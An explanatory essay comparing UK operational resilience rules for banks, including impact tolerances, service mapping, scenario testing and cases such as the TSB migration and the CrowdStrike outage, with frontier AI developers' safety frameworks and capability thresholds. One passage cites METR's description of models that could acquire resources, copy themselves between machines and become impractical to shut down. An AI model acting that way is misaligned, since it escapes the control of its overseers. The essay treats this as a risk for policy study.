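# What frontier AI safety frameworks could borrow from operational resilience regulation

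## What are operational resilience rules and frontier AI safety frameworks?

Operational resilience rules are financial regulations that require banks, insurers and similar firms to prepare for failures in the services they provide. Frontier AI safety frameworks are policies in which the developers of the most capable AI models set out how they will assess and limit severe risks from those models. Both concern organisations whose failures can hurt people outside them. A UK bank must state how long a service such as payments can be down before the harm becomes intolerable, whereas an AI developer states which abilities would make a model too dangerous to build or release without stronger safeguards.

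The Bank of England's *Building the UK financial sector's operational resilience* (2018) gives an example of a limit from the financial sector. The Bank operates CHAPS, a British system for high-value payments, and its limit is that all payments should settle by the end of the operating day, even in extreme circumstances. In the 2025 policy of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, one threshold was the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The wording appears in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve developers' policies by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The CHAPS limit concerns the effect of a disruption on users, whatever its cause, while Anthropic's threshold concerns what a model can do, even if nobody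 has yet used it to cause harm.

### The financial rules

Three UK authorities jointly issued the 2018 discussion paper: the Bank of England, which supervises payment systems and clearing houses; the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is responsible for the soundness of banks and insurers; and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which is responsible for consumers and markets. Disruptions at the Visa payment system and at TSB, a retail bank, had recently affected customers. The authorities proposed that boards should assume their systems would fail and plan for that, as well as trying to make failure less likely. They argued that nobody can prevent every risk and that firms often discover what a service depends on only after something has gone wrong.

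The idea of a time limit had some precedent. International principles for payment systems and clearing houses encouraged operators to aim to resume critical operations within two hours of a disruption. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the financial system as a whole, was also working out how long a cyber incident could interrupt vital services before it caused material economic damage. The discussion paper applied the idea much more widely, and suggested that even a financial adviser with a handful of employees could usefully ask how long the business would survive without giving advice.

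A formal consultation followed in December 2019, and the Covid-19 pandemic lengthened it by six months. The final rules came out in March 2021, with two deadlines to follow. In the joint paper that accompanied the rules, the Bank of England's *Operational resilience* (2021), the authorities said they acted because many firms might not be planning sufficiently for disruption and so would manage it badly.

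- By 31 March 2022, firms had to identify their important business services and set an impact tolerance for each.
- By 31 March 2025 at the latest, they had to be able to stay within those tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios, meaning serious disruptions that could realistically happen.

Some firms had objected that repairing weaknesses can take much longer than three years. The regulators kept the final deadline but let each firm propose a reasonable time before then.

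An important business service is one that a firm provides to outside users and whose disruption could endanger the firm, its customers or the financial system. Transferring money between accounts could qualify. A bank's own payroll is internal and so doesn't qualify, but the bank would still have to examine it if a service to outside users depended on it. An impact tolerance is the maximum tolerable disruption to an important business service. It always includes a time limit, either a number of hours or a fixed point such as the end of the day, and a firm may add other measures, such as the volume of interrupted transactions.

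### The AI frameworks

The idea for the first AI frameworks came largely from METR, then called ARC Evals, and from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. No regulator designed these frameworks. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines an RSP as a policy that specifies what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protective measures, and when it would be too dangerous to continue without better ones.

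Anthropic (2023) put the first developer policy into effect on 19 September 2023. The policy was modelled on the US government's biosafety levels, which require laboratories to take stricter precautions with more dangerous biological materials. Anthropic applied the same approach to models, and undertook to pause training or delay a release if it became able to build models more capable than it could protect. The company acknowledged a weakness in the comparison, which is that the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that exist, while its own upper levels were for systems that nobody had built. It therefore defined only the level its models had reached and the next one up, and promised to define each further level before it was needed.

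In its announcement, Anthropic also compared the policy to the safety testing that car and aircraft makers do before a product goes on sale. Both comparisons come from fields where the aim is to contain a hazard or keep an unsafe product off the market. The financial regulators were thinking about outages, which interrupt services already in use.

A capability threshold is a described level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model has reached it or may have. A safeguard is any measure that keeps a capable model from causing harm, such as a filter on requests, a restriction on who may use the model, or protection against theft. METR gave the example of a model that could take a would-be terrorist through the laboratory steps for making a biological weapon. Its developer would have to make sure that no user could get that help, and would need security strong enough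 to stop anyone from stealing the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model, and filters and monitoring on the developer's servers can't prevent misuse of that copy.

The practice spread through an international summit in Seoul, where the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024 that sixteen companies had agreed to publish safety frameworks. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists all sixteen, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve developers with published policies, nine of which contained capability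 thresholds.

In AGORA's archived copy of the Seoul commitments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies undertook to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced. The FCA also uses "intolerable" to describe the harm to clients that marks a bank's limit. The signatories could define their thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. A limit on harm would also have met the commitment, but most developers chose capability thresholds.

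Lawmakers then built on that choice. California's SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025, is the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. It requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and to describe the thresholds they use to judge whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act also covers only large developers of frontier models, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. In the European Union, a code of practice accompanies the AI Act, the Union's general law on AI. Developers that sign the code agree to define measurable tiers of risk in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. They may also use estimates of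 risk or other measures, which could include a limit on harm, but only in addition to the capability tiers.

### Who writes them, who enforces them and whom they protect

Banks and AI developers both choose their own limits, but the two systems differ in how much freedom they give the company. A bank's board must approve the list of important business services, the impact tolerances and a written self-assessment. The Prudential Regulation Authority decides what each tolerance must protect. A bank must set it at the point where any further disruption would put at risk the bank's own safety and soundness or, for the most important banks, the stability of the UK financial system. The FCA's rules require a tolerance at the point where further disruption could cause intolerable harm to clients or endanger markets. One service may therefore need two tolerances, although a bank may set both at the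 same point where appropriate.

These duties are in the regulators' rulebooks, and a bank cannot exempt itself from them. In 2018 the authorities also expected that supervisors would sometimes ask a firm to change its tolerance, either because they knew something the firm did not or because they judged the risk differently.

An AI developer writes and approves its own framework, and can rewrite it. Anthropic's board approved the 2023 policy and had to approve any change after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is part of the company's own governance. By 26 May 2026, Anthropic had put eight versions into effect, including a comprehensive rewrite that February (Anthropic, 2026). Frequent revision can be done in good faith, since the technology changes quickly and the company said from the start that it would correct course. But a limit constrains a developer less if the developer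 can change it than if an outsider can enforce it, and METR wrote in 2023 that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

The new laws partly close this gap. In California, the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty from a developer that does not comply, according to law firm Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). In the EU, the European Commission enforces the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models. California also requires a developer to comply with its own framework, which makes a published promise a legal duty. But the developer still sets its own thresholds, and SB 53's passage on thresholds has no equivalent of the PRA's instruction on where a tolerance must be set.

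The rules and frameworks also differ in whom they protect. The financial rules protect a firm's clients, an insurer's policyholders, the firm itself and the wider financial system. The PRA expects a firm to consider whether it can identify a service's users, since the effects of a disruption are clear only if it can. Anthropic's first policy covered catastrophes directly caused by an AI model, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The victims might never have used the model or heard of the company. A developer that wanted to set a limit on harm therefore couldn't start from a list of customers, as a bank can when it works out how much disruption they could bear.

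### Assuming failure and preventing harm

The comparison with banking depends on whether AI frameworks should assume that safeguards will fail and limit the resulting harm, or try to prevent dangerous capabilities from causing any harm.

The resilience rules still include prevention. The PRA defines operational resilience as the ability to prevent, adapt to, respond to, recover from and learn from disruptions. The 2018 paper likewise called on firms to prevent disruption as far as practicable. The assumption of failure applies only to how a firm sets its tolerance and how it tests itself. When a bank sets a tolerance, it must disregard the cause and likelihood of the disruption, and when it runs a test, it concentrates on response and recovery. Good preventive controls remain worth having, but a bank cannot use them as proof that it would cope if they failed.

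AI frameworks contain some plans for failure. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for maximum response times to jailbreaks (techniques for getting a model past its safeguards) once models reached the next level of capability. METR listed "response" among the parts of a good policy, but chiefly meant readiness to pause development when capabilities ran ahead of protections, which is a response to test results rather than to actual harm. Anthropic's policy also put rough numbers on harm, but only to define the catastrophes the company wanted to prevent. The company did not have to show that it could keep harm below those numbers after a safeguard had failed.

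Such a ceiling is desirable because a capability threshold works only if the developer notices that a model has reached it. METR warned in 2023 that the science of testing for catastrophic risks was very new and might not produce reliable early warnings. If a test misses a dangerous ability, the stronger safeguards that depend on the result may never come into force. The regulators argued in 2018 that firms cannot prevent everything and learn some of their weaknesses only from failures. That argument seems to apply at least as strongly here.

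The argument for keeping the emphasis on prevention is that some AI failures cannot be undone. Setting an impact tolerance of two days makes sense only if someone can end the disruption in that time. A bank whose payment system breaks down can usually repair it and process the payments late, even if some customers have suffered in the meantime, but a developer cannot recall model weights that someone has copied. METR also described models that could acquire resources and copy themselves from machine to machine, and thought they might be impractical to shut down if even a small number of people supported them.

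## How does a bank set an impact tolerance and test whether it can keep to it?

A bank can usually restore a service after it fails, so its board needs to know how quickly that has to happen. The PRA, part of the Bank of England, explains how firms should work this out in SS1/21, a supervisory statement that accompanies its binding rules. A firm chooses its important business services, sets an impact tolerance for each one, maps what the service depends on and tests whether it could recover in time. It then fixes the weaknesses it finds, writes a self-assessment and presents the results to its board. Firms review their services and maps at least once a year, and the PRA expects their tests to become harder as their resilience improves.

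### Choosing the services

The PRA expects a firm's list of important services to be relatively short, because the firm has to build a high level of resilience for every service on it. The same service may be important at one firm and minor at another, so the PRA lets each firm choose its own rather than setting a standard list, but every firm must identify at least one.

How a firm defines a service affects what it later has to recover. "Mortgages" is too broad because it covers many services and activities, whereas paying out a mortgage loan is a single service with an identifiable user. A definition can also be too narrow. The Bank of England's 2021 response to the consultation gives the example of a bank that lists its cash machines as an important service. If the bank could provide cash another way, it might do better to list "access to cash", because it could then stay within its tolerance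 while the machines were still broken.

A firm generally shouldn't assume that competitors will serve its customers during an outage. The FCA tells firms to consider whether clients could get the service elsewhere, but only as one factor among many. In 2024 the FCA found that a few firms had left services off their lists on the grounds that a competitor could provide them.

### Finding the limit

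Paragraph 3.7 of SS1/21 describes one way to set a tolerance. The firm imagines that a service has stopped for a certain period and judges whether the outage would put the firm or the financial system at risk. If not, it imagines longer outages until it finds the shortest one that would. The PRA's binding rule puts the limit at that point. A bank that expected a threat to UK financial stability after five days would set its tolerance at no more than five days.

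The Bank of England worked through three cases in its December 2019 consultation, and the FCA's *Building operational resilience* (2021) adds some of its own. All the firms are fictional.

| Firm | Service | What the firm fears | Impact tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| New bank offering only current accounts | Balance checking | After four days, customers withdraw their money or investors stop funding the bank | 84 hours |
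| Large member of CHAPS | Payments on behalf of other institutions | After more than a day, those institutions cannot make housing payments or lend to companies | End of the business day |
| Insurer | Annuity payments | After more than two days, vulnerable customers cannot buy basic goods | 36 hours |
| Payments firm | Electronic wallet | Customers with no other access to their money cannot pay bills | 2 hours |
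| Motor insurer | Claims handling | Customers wait too long for a courtesy car | 2 days |

The new bank's limit falls half a day before the point at which it expects serious trouble. The Bank wanted a specific figure, so "less than four days" would not have been enough. A tolerance must also hold at the busiest times, so a payments firm cannot base its limit on a quiet Sunday.

A bank might add another measure to the time limit, for instance by deciding that a service must not run below a certain percentage of normal capacity for more than a set number of hours. Some respondents wanted the FCA to make the time limit optional. The FCA kept it compulsory because it wanted firms to plan for threats that leave little time to react, and because a common measure allows firms to be compared.

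One of the FCA's examples shows the difficulty with that decision. An investment manager could not find a single tolerance for the service that generates its trading orders. It relied on limits it already had for related processes, including a £30 million threshold for pay-outs on trading errors. The example contains no time limit. When the main danger is a wrong trade, the size of the error may matter more than the length of the outage.

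A tolerance also has to allow for time after the repair, because a firm usually has to work through a backlog before customers are out of danger. The FCA noted that firms therefore tend to set their target for restoring the system well inside the impact tolerance.

### Ignoring cause, probability and frequency

Under paragraph 3.5, firms must disregard a disruption's cause and probability when they set an impact tolerance. This distinguishes it from a risk appetite, which states how much risk a firm is willing to run and under which a very damaging event can be acceptable if it is rare enough. On the Bank of England's chart of impact against likelihood, the line for risk appetite changes with likelihood, while the line for impact tolerance stays at the same high level of impact. A risk appetite also tends to reflect a firm's corporate objectives, whereas an impact tolerance has to reflect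 the regulator's.

One respondent wanted general insurers to be allowed to test against events with a probability closer to one in 200 years. The PRA kept its policy, replying that general insurers are not immune to cyber attacks and should know which services they would have to resume first, and how soon.

Paragraph 3.13 also excludes frequency. A two-day tolerance applies to each disruption separately, and a firm does not add up its outages over the year. The Bank of England reasoned that a tolerance identifies how quickly a firm should be able to restore a service, which a running total would not do. Under this rule, a bank could have a one-day outage every month without exceeding a two-day tolerance, and its customers might reasonably find that unacceptable. Respondents raised a similar concern with the FCA, which still told firms to set their limits based on a single disruption.

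The regulators changed the policy to deal with several services failing at once. In paragraph 3.3, they tell a firm to consider the failure of related services when it sets each tolerance. People who lose online banking can phone the bank or withdraw cash, but if all three services fail together, customers will be harmed sooner.

### What counts as intolerable harm?

The FCA chose not to define the "intolerable harm" that marks its limit, because what is intolerable varies between firms and sectors. It says that intolerable harm is much more severe than ordinary harm or inconvenience, and that consumers cannot easily recover from it. For example, a firm may be unable to return a client to the correct financial position, or the client may have suffered serious non-financial effects that nobody can properly remedy. The FCA expects firms to remedy ordinary harm or inconvenience so that clients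 feel no ill effects in the medium or long term.

So the test depends largely on whether the firm can repair the damage. If a customer has to pay a bill on Monday instead of Friday, the bank can put that right by refunding the late fee. But the same delay might cause another customer to lose a house purchase, which a refund wouldn't repair.

*SYSC 15A Operational resilience*, the chapter of the FCA's handbook that contains the rules, lists ten factors for firms to consider. They include the number and vulnerability of clients, their financial losses, any loss of data and whether the problem could spread to other firms. Intolerable harm to a single client is enough to meet the definition, so a service with few users can still be important.

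One respondent argued that a limit set at the point of intolerable harm comes too late, and that an earlier limit would leave time for preventive measures. The FCA answered that firms are free to prevent disruption and should build enough resilience before they reach the limit. That answer is adequate if firms correctly judge when harm becomes intolerable, but a firm that sets its limit too late could stay within it while customers suffered harm that the firm could not repair.

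Firms have found this judgement difficult. In 2024 the FCA found that tolerances varied widely, that firms gave limited explanation of when harm would become intolerable, and that most used time as their only measure. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings from multi-firm review on operational resilience* (2026) reports that the FCA saw good practice in its next review, but still wanted firms to be able to identify when a disruption would harm consumers and when it would affect the market.

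### Why one service can have two limits

Paragraph 4.11 of SS1/21 contains the example of a custodian, a firm that holds securities for small and medium-sized asset managers and investment firms. If the service stops, the custodian expects two kinds of damage:

- After six hours, customers have trouble settling transactions, which creates a risk of harm to consumers.
- After eight hours, the damage to the custodian's reputation threatens its own safety and soundness.

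The FCA tolerance, which protects consumers, is therefore six hours, and the PRA tolerance, which protects the firm, is eight. A seven-hour outage would exceed the FCA tolerance, and the FCA would expect the custodian to report it, but the custodian would still have an hour left under its PRA tolerance.

Twenty-five respondents challenged the requirement to set two tolerances, which they considered impractical and burdensome. The PRA kept it because each authority has to write rules that serve its own legal objectives, but accepted that firms may concentrate on the stricter limit. The custodian in the example invests in its systems so that it can recover within six hours, which also meets the eight-hour limit.

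A firm that takes this route must show that it has considered the PRA's objectives and that its recovery arrangements would also work over the longer period. It must also test with the longer limit in mind. Otherwise it might consider only disruptions it could end in six hours, and overlook a more serious one that would threaten the firm itself. The Bank of England made clear that a disruption could endanger some firms before it caused intolerable harm to their customers.

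### Mapping what a service depends on

After setting a tolerance, a firm documents the people, processes, technology, facilities and information that the service needs. This map has to be detailed enough to reveal weaknesses and help the firm design tests. If a trading firm needs its risk managers to clear each trade, it has to map the clearance process and make it resilient, but it doesn't have to do this for the rest of the risk department.

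Mapping can also reveal backups that could fail along with the main service. A bank might expect customers to switch to telephone banking when its website fails, and then discover that both rely on the same system to check a customer's identity. The FCA tells firms not to assume in their tests that a substitute will keep working if it shares systems, processes or people with the failed service.

Many of the resources belong to other companies, such as cloud providers. Under paragraph 5.7, the firm remains responsible if a supplier causes it to exceed its tolerance. Some respondents objected that they had little bargaining power over large suppliers, which might be slow to cooperate. The PRA kept the firm responsible but accepted that it could sometimes rely on evidence that the supplier had run its own tests.

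### Testing the response

Under paragraph 6.1, a test focuses on what the firm does after a failure. In a test of a data centre failure, the firm would assume it had lost the building and measure how long its staff take to get the service running somewhere else.

Firms may test on paper, in a simulation or on live systems, although a live test must not create a material risk of a real disruption. By 2024 the FCA expected firms to be moving from desk-based exercises to tests that produce data, such as switching a service to its backup systems. The FCA also tells firms to consider at least these scenarios:

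- corruption, deletion or manipulation of critical data
- loss of facilities or key people
- loss of a critical supplier
- disruption at other firms in the market
- loss or reduced provision of the underlying technology.

A firm can make a scenario harder by removing more resources or keeping a resource unavailable for longer. It must be able to stay within its tolerance in any severe but plausible scenario. Under paragraph 6.10, it does not have to do so in circumstances that are "beyond severe or implausible". The PRA's example is a loss of power, transport or telecommunications, which might prevent some firms from recovering in time.

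The boundary between a severe scenario and an excused one therefore matters a great deal, but the regulators have not defined it. Seventeen respondents asked the PRA for more clarity. One said that before 2020 people would have thought a pandemic about as plausible as a war or a large terrorist attack. The PRA declined to give a definition or a list because firms might then test themselves against too narrow a range of events. It suggested that firms look at past incidents and near misses, including those in other industries. The Investment Association (2024), which represents investment managers, concluded that choosing scenarios always involves some subjective professional judgement.

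A firm ignores probability when it sets an impact tolerance, but it needs some idea of how likely a scenario is to decide whether it is plausible. The PRA deals with this problem only partly, by telling firms not to spend too much time on relative probabilities.

It also argued that firms have good reason to choose demanding scenarios, since a board that chooses mild ones is taking inappropriate risks with its own business. This is convincing for losses that fall on the firm, but less so for losses that fall on customers or other banks. Much therefore depends on supervisors, who ask firms how and why they chose their scenarios. Regulators can also say which events they consider plausible. In March 2026 the FCA named the previous year's outages at Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare, and the cyber attacks on Jaguar, M&S and the Co-op, as severe but plausible events that firms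 should consider in their tests.

Paragraph 6.12 also tells firms to include scenarios in which they expect to exceed their tolerance. A firm that tests only scenarios it can survive will not learn where its limits are. If it can recover from the loss of one data centre but not two, its managers and supervisors should know. The board then has to judge whether failure in that scenario is acceptable and explain its reasoning to supervisors. It cannot simply accept failure in a severe but plausible scenario, because the binding rule requires the firm to stay within its tolerance there.

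A firm can sometimes limit the harm even when it cannot restore the service in time. The FCA distinguishes recovery plans, which bring the service back, from response plans, which set out what the firm will do in the meantime. For example, a bank might make its most urgent payments by hand. In the self-assessments it reviewed before its 2024 observations, the FCA found that most firms relied on recovery alone, and it found limited evidence that firms had tested their response plans.

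### When a service should stay down

Under paragraph 6.6, a service that is running is still outside its tolerance if it has "insufficient integrity", meaning that users cannot rely on it to be correct. If an app shows customers the wrong balance, the disruption has not ended, even though the app is available. Firms therefore have to test their recovery from corrupted data as well as from outages.

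Suspending a service is sometimes safer than continuing it (paragraph 3.15). A bank that cannot be sure its payment records are accurate may do more damage by processing payments than by stopping them. The FCA gives the example of a service that could spread a computer virus if the firm restarted it. A firm that resumes a compromised service in those circumstances has not stayed within its tolerance, even if it meets the deadline.

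Without this rule, a time limit would give firms a reason to switch a faulty service back on. The PRA also says that a tolerance should not force a firm into inappropriate action during a disruption, and it expects firms to consider in advance when they might deliberately miss the limit. A firm that deliberately misses it should still notify the FCA. The firm may also restore a reduced service if this is safe and the benefits outweigh the disadvantages of waiting for a full repair.

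### Repairs, self-assessment and the board

When mapping or testing reveals a weakness, the firm has to act on it. The PRA tells firms to prioritise by the damage a disruption could do, how short the tolerance is and how far the firm is from meeting it. A complicated business model is unlikely to excuse a firm, because the PRA regards complexity as a weakness that the firm should address. Rapid technological change may be a reason for a firm to fall outside its tolerance temporarily, since improvements take time.

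The FCA expects firms to retest after a repair to confirm that it worked. Repairs can be expensive. According to the FCA, firms have invested in standby data centres, new processing centres and backups that nobody can alter, so they can recover from a cyber attack.

The firm then records its work in a written self-assessment. It lists its services and tolerances with the reasons for each, describes its mapping and tests, and identifies the remaining weaknesses and how long it needs to fix them. It must also specify the scenarios in which it could not stay within its tolerances. Firms must give the document to supervisors on request but do not have to publish it. The PRA requires them to keep versions from the previous three years, and the FCA requires six years.

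The board members who must approve this work don't all need to be technical experts, but together they must know enough to challenge the managers who did it. Some firms argued that a board should challenge the resilience strategy, not set it. The PRA kept the duty to approve, and it expects a senior executive to take overall responsibility for carrying out the policy. The board also makes the budget decisions that affect how resilient a firm can be.

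### How other rules compare

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulators, issued principles for operational resilience in 2021. They focus on outcomes and are close to the UK approach, partly because the UK authorities helped to write them. The Bank of England compared its policy with the committee's draft of August 2020 and found the same main ideas, including scenario tests and a tolerance that does not assume zero failure. However, the draft linked a bank's tolerance to its own risk appetite, capacity and profile, while the PRA ties it more directly to the public interest. The UK authorities still consider the two approaches aligned.

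Australia also sets an outcome limit, and combines it with requirements for risk controls. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority's (APRA's) *CPS 230* (2023) requires banks, insurers and pension funds to keep critical operations within tolerance levels through severe disruptions, have effective internal controls and manage the risks from their suppliers. Grant Thornton's *Critical operations* lists the tolerances that a board must set for each operation: the maximum length or volume of disruption, the maximum loss of data and the minimum level of service. UK firms must set only the time limit and may choose the other measures themselves. The Australian standard took effect on 1 July 2025, with an extra year for smaller institutions to meet some of the requirements, as APRA's *Response to submissions* (2024) explains. The standard also requires institutions to prevent disruption to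 critical operations as far as practicable, a duty that APRA's *Prudential Practice Guide CPG 230 Operational Risk Management* (2026) repeats.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) relies much more on prescribed controls and specifically covers information and communications technology. It requires financial firms to set up early warning indicators, record all technology-related incidents and classify them by criteria such as duration, data loss and the number of clients affected. After a major incident, a firm must send the authorities an initial notification, an intermediate report and a final report on the causes. Even small firms under a simplified version of the rules must monitor their systems continuously and keep backups.

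DORA requires firms to test their continuity plans, and the regulators who write the detailed standards must ensure that the tests cover cases in which a critical function fails or deteriorates to an unacceptable level. According to the text of the Act on the website of the law firm Hannes Snellman, a firm's resilience strategy must also set a risk tolerance in line with its risk appetite and analyse its "impact tolerance" for technology disruptions. This analysis is one item in a strategy that also covers security objectives and performance indicators, whereas in the UK the impact tolerance is the standard that the firm has to meet.

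## Have the resilience rules made banks fail less badly?

Over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018, shortly before the UK authorities published their first proposals on operational resilience, TSB moved its customers to a new computer system and then could not serve many of them properly. TSB had left Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but still ran on Lloyds' systems. Its new owner, the Spanish bank Sabadell, wanted to move it to a version of its own platform, which a subsidiary called SABIS would build and operate.

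The data transferred successfully, but the platform began to fail almost at once. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2022), people who couldn't log in phoned the bank instead, which overloaded the phone system, and queues then built up in branches whose own technology was running slowly. The problems affected every branch and a significant proportion of TSB's 5.2 million customers. TSB did not return to normal until 10 December, almost eight months later. By April 2019 it had received 225,492 complaints and paid £32.7 million in redress. Freshfields' *Lessons from the TSB IT Migration on Senior Management Responsibility*, a law firm's briefing, puts the quantifiable costs at more than £300 million.

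In December 2022 the FCA fined TSB £29.75 million and the PRA fined it £18.9 million, after a 30% discount for settling. The Bank of England said the regulators had found that TSB controlled the project and its outsourcing risks poorly. The PRA later fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 over his supervision of the outsourcing, according to a separate announcement from the Bank.

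One of the mistakes was to test only one of the new platform's two data centres. The platform used both at once, so that key systems would keep running if one failed. TSB had planned to test them together, but a few weeks before the switch it accepted SABIS's proposal to change the plan. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2022), TSB's IT staff took this decision informally and did not refer it upwards, because they did not see it as a risk. Configuration errors in the two centres later disrupted the app and online banking.

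TSB also knew too little about its suppliers. SABIS relied on 85 other companies, and TSB accepted written assurances of readiness that were partly statements of what the suppliers hoped to do. The bank could not return to the Lloyds system once the data had moved.

TSB had a figure that resembled an impact tolerance, having noted that an interruption of more than 24 hours in its critical suppliers' services would materially affect its business. But its crisis exercises assumed that staff would resolve any incident within a few days, and its incident playbooks covered only the first 48 hours. TSB told the FCA that it would not have gone ahead if it had thought a failure on this scale might occur. The FCA concluded that TSB's contingency plans were inadequate because the bank had planned for "bumps in the road" rather than a failure of this size.

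The regulators fined TSB under older rules on governance, risk management and outsourcing, and the PRA says its 2021 framework consolidates many existing requirements. The main addition was the impact tolerance.

### Outages at the largest banks

The House of Commons Treasury Committee called the level and frequency of disruption "unacceptable" in 2019, according to Financial Reporter's *Regulators ordered to reduce 'unacceptable' number of financial services IT failures*. The regulators agreed, in their reply to the committee's *IT failures in the Financial Services Sector*, that better operational resilience would reduce the number and impact of incidents.

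The rules are better suited to reducing the impact of outages than their number, since a bank can have many short outages without exceeding its tolerance. The Bank of England also thinks that a single firm's outage does not necessarily threaten financial stability, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Treasury Committee letter to bank and building society CEOs* (2025). Barclays accepted a broader test in written evidence to MPs, arguing that a firm's record should include how well it prevents disruption, how it responds and how it treats the customers affected.

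In 2025 the committee obtained figures from nine large banks and building societies. Cyprus Mail's *Britain's top banks clocked up 33 days worth of IT glitches* (2025) reported that they had at least 158 IT failures between January 2023 and February 2025, lasting at least 803 hours in total. The average failure therefore lasted about five hours. *Resilience of banking*, an article from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, lists problems at suppliers and planned changes to systems as the most common causes. Both were also involved in TSB's failure in 2018.

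The total left out two recent outages, at Barclays and Lloyds, that fell on payday for many people. The Barclays outage began at 9:48am on Friday 31 January 2025, when a software fault slowed the mainframe that supports the bank's deposits, overdrafts and debit cards. The app and online banking came back at 1:30 the next morning, but customers had more trouble from 8am until about midday.

Barclays (2025) told the committee that 5% of login attempts on the Friday failed. Of the customers who logged in, 17% tried to make a payment, and 56% of those attempts failed. The 56% figure, which news reports picked up, covers only payments through the app and online banking. Debit cards and cash machines worked most of the time. In a later letter, Maru (2025), the chief executive of Barclays UK, reported that the outage had affected 12% of retail and business customers, another 1% whom the bank had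 identified as vulnerable, and 45% of corporate clients in one division.

Barclays expected to pay £5 million to £7.5 million for distress and inconvenience. BBC's *Banks to pay customers millions after month's worth of IT outages* describes a woman and her disabled daughter who spent three nights away from home because the outage had delayed their house move. It isn't clear whether this would count as intolerable harm. The committee did not ask Barclays for its impact tolerance, and the bank did not give one in its reply, so nobody outside the bank and its supervisors can tell from this correspondence whether the outage exceeded the tolerance.

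Smaller disruptions have continued since the final deadline of March 2025. On 27 July 2026, customers of several UK banks and banking apps reported problems with transfers and payments, according to PYMNTS's *UK Banking Customers Face Transfer and Payment Glitches* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Lloyds Banking App Outage Frustrates UK Customers* (2026) reported that a fault three weeks later locked thousands of people out of their accounts at Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland.

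In a different kind of failure, on 12 March 2026, Lloyds' app and website were running, but some customers could see other people's transactions. Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, called it "an alarming breach of data confidentiality" (Reuters, *UK lawmakers question Lloyds over account glitch that exposed customers' details*, 2026). The glitch exposed the data of nearly 450,000 customers (FStech, *Lloyds glitch exposed data of nearly 450,000 customers*). It came from a software defect in an overnight update, and when Retail Banker International published *Lloyds admits IT glitch*, the bank had paid £139,000 to 3,625 people and had not identified any customer who had lost money.

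Lloyds fixed the fault quickly, so a tolerance measured only in hours would make the incident look minor. A limit on the number of customers whose data the bank exposed would have been more useful. The FCA had already urged firms in 2024 to add measures other than time.

### How prepared were firms for CrowdStrike?

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, a cyber security company, sent out a faulty software update that crashed Windows computers. The fault hit many financial firms at once, so the FCA could see how firms with different levels of preparation coped.

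The FCA's *CrowdStrike outage* reports minimal harm to consumers. Firms that had mapped their important business services knew which systems to restore first. Those that had mapped their suppliers, and their suppliers' suppliers, could quickly work out where they were exposed. Testing scenarios in which several services failed at once also helped firms, and those with tested communication plans could inform customers sooner.

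There were weaknesses too. Some affected firms provided services to other regulated firms, which made the disruption worse. Reports to the FCA varied widely in how prompt and complete they were. Some firms realised they needed to look for single points of failure, and considered using more than one operating system so that one faulty update could not disable everything.

This is the best evidence that mapping and testing help in a real incident, and it fits the reasoning behind the rules. However, the FCA did not publish recovery times for prepared and unprepared firms. Well-run firms may be more likely to draw good maps, and they may also recover quickly for other reasons, such as better IT staff. The FCA was also assessing the effects of its own policy. Consumer harm was low, but that doesn't show how much harm the same fault would have caused without the rules.

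The cloud outages of 2025 raised a harder problem, since a bank can't repair a cloud provider's systems. In its March 2026 review, nearly a year after the final deadline, the FCA acknowledged that many firms would find it a "complex challenge" to stay within tolerance in some scenarios, particularly a severe cyber attack or a significant outage at a supplier. The FCA regarded the 2025 cloud outages as severe but plausible.

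According to the same review, firms had done significant work by March 2025 to gain assurance that they could recover in time. Both statements may be true if that assurance came mainly from less demanding scenarios. But for some of the most serious threats, many firms still seem to be working towards what the rules already require.

### What did supervisors find?

The 2024 and 2026 reviews suggest that firms have become better at documenting how their services work than at proving that they would recover. In 2026 the FCA reported progress in every area. According to the law firm HFW's summary, *FCA publishes insights and observations on operational resilience a year on*, the best firms explained how they had identified the point of harm, used real incidents to adjust their tolerances and combined time limits with other measures.

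Maps had also improved, with more firms covering people, buildings and suppliers. Some had checked whether too many staff worked in one location, though others still concentrated on technology. Covington's *UK Operational Resilience Rules* (2026), another law firm's summary, reports the FCA's concern that incomplete maps, especially of suppliers, can prevent a firm from finding and fixing its weaknesses.

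The FCA's most serious criticism concerned testing. Some firms stated that they could recover from any scenario, without evidence that they had tested this sufficiently. Such a claim suggests that a firm's scenarios were too mild, and the FCA questioned how boards could have been confident enough to approve it. Some firms also reported few or no vulnerabilities, despite limited evidence that they had looked for them properly.

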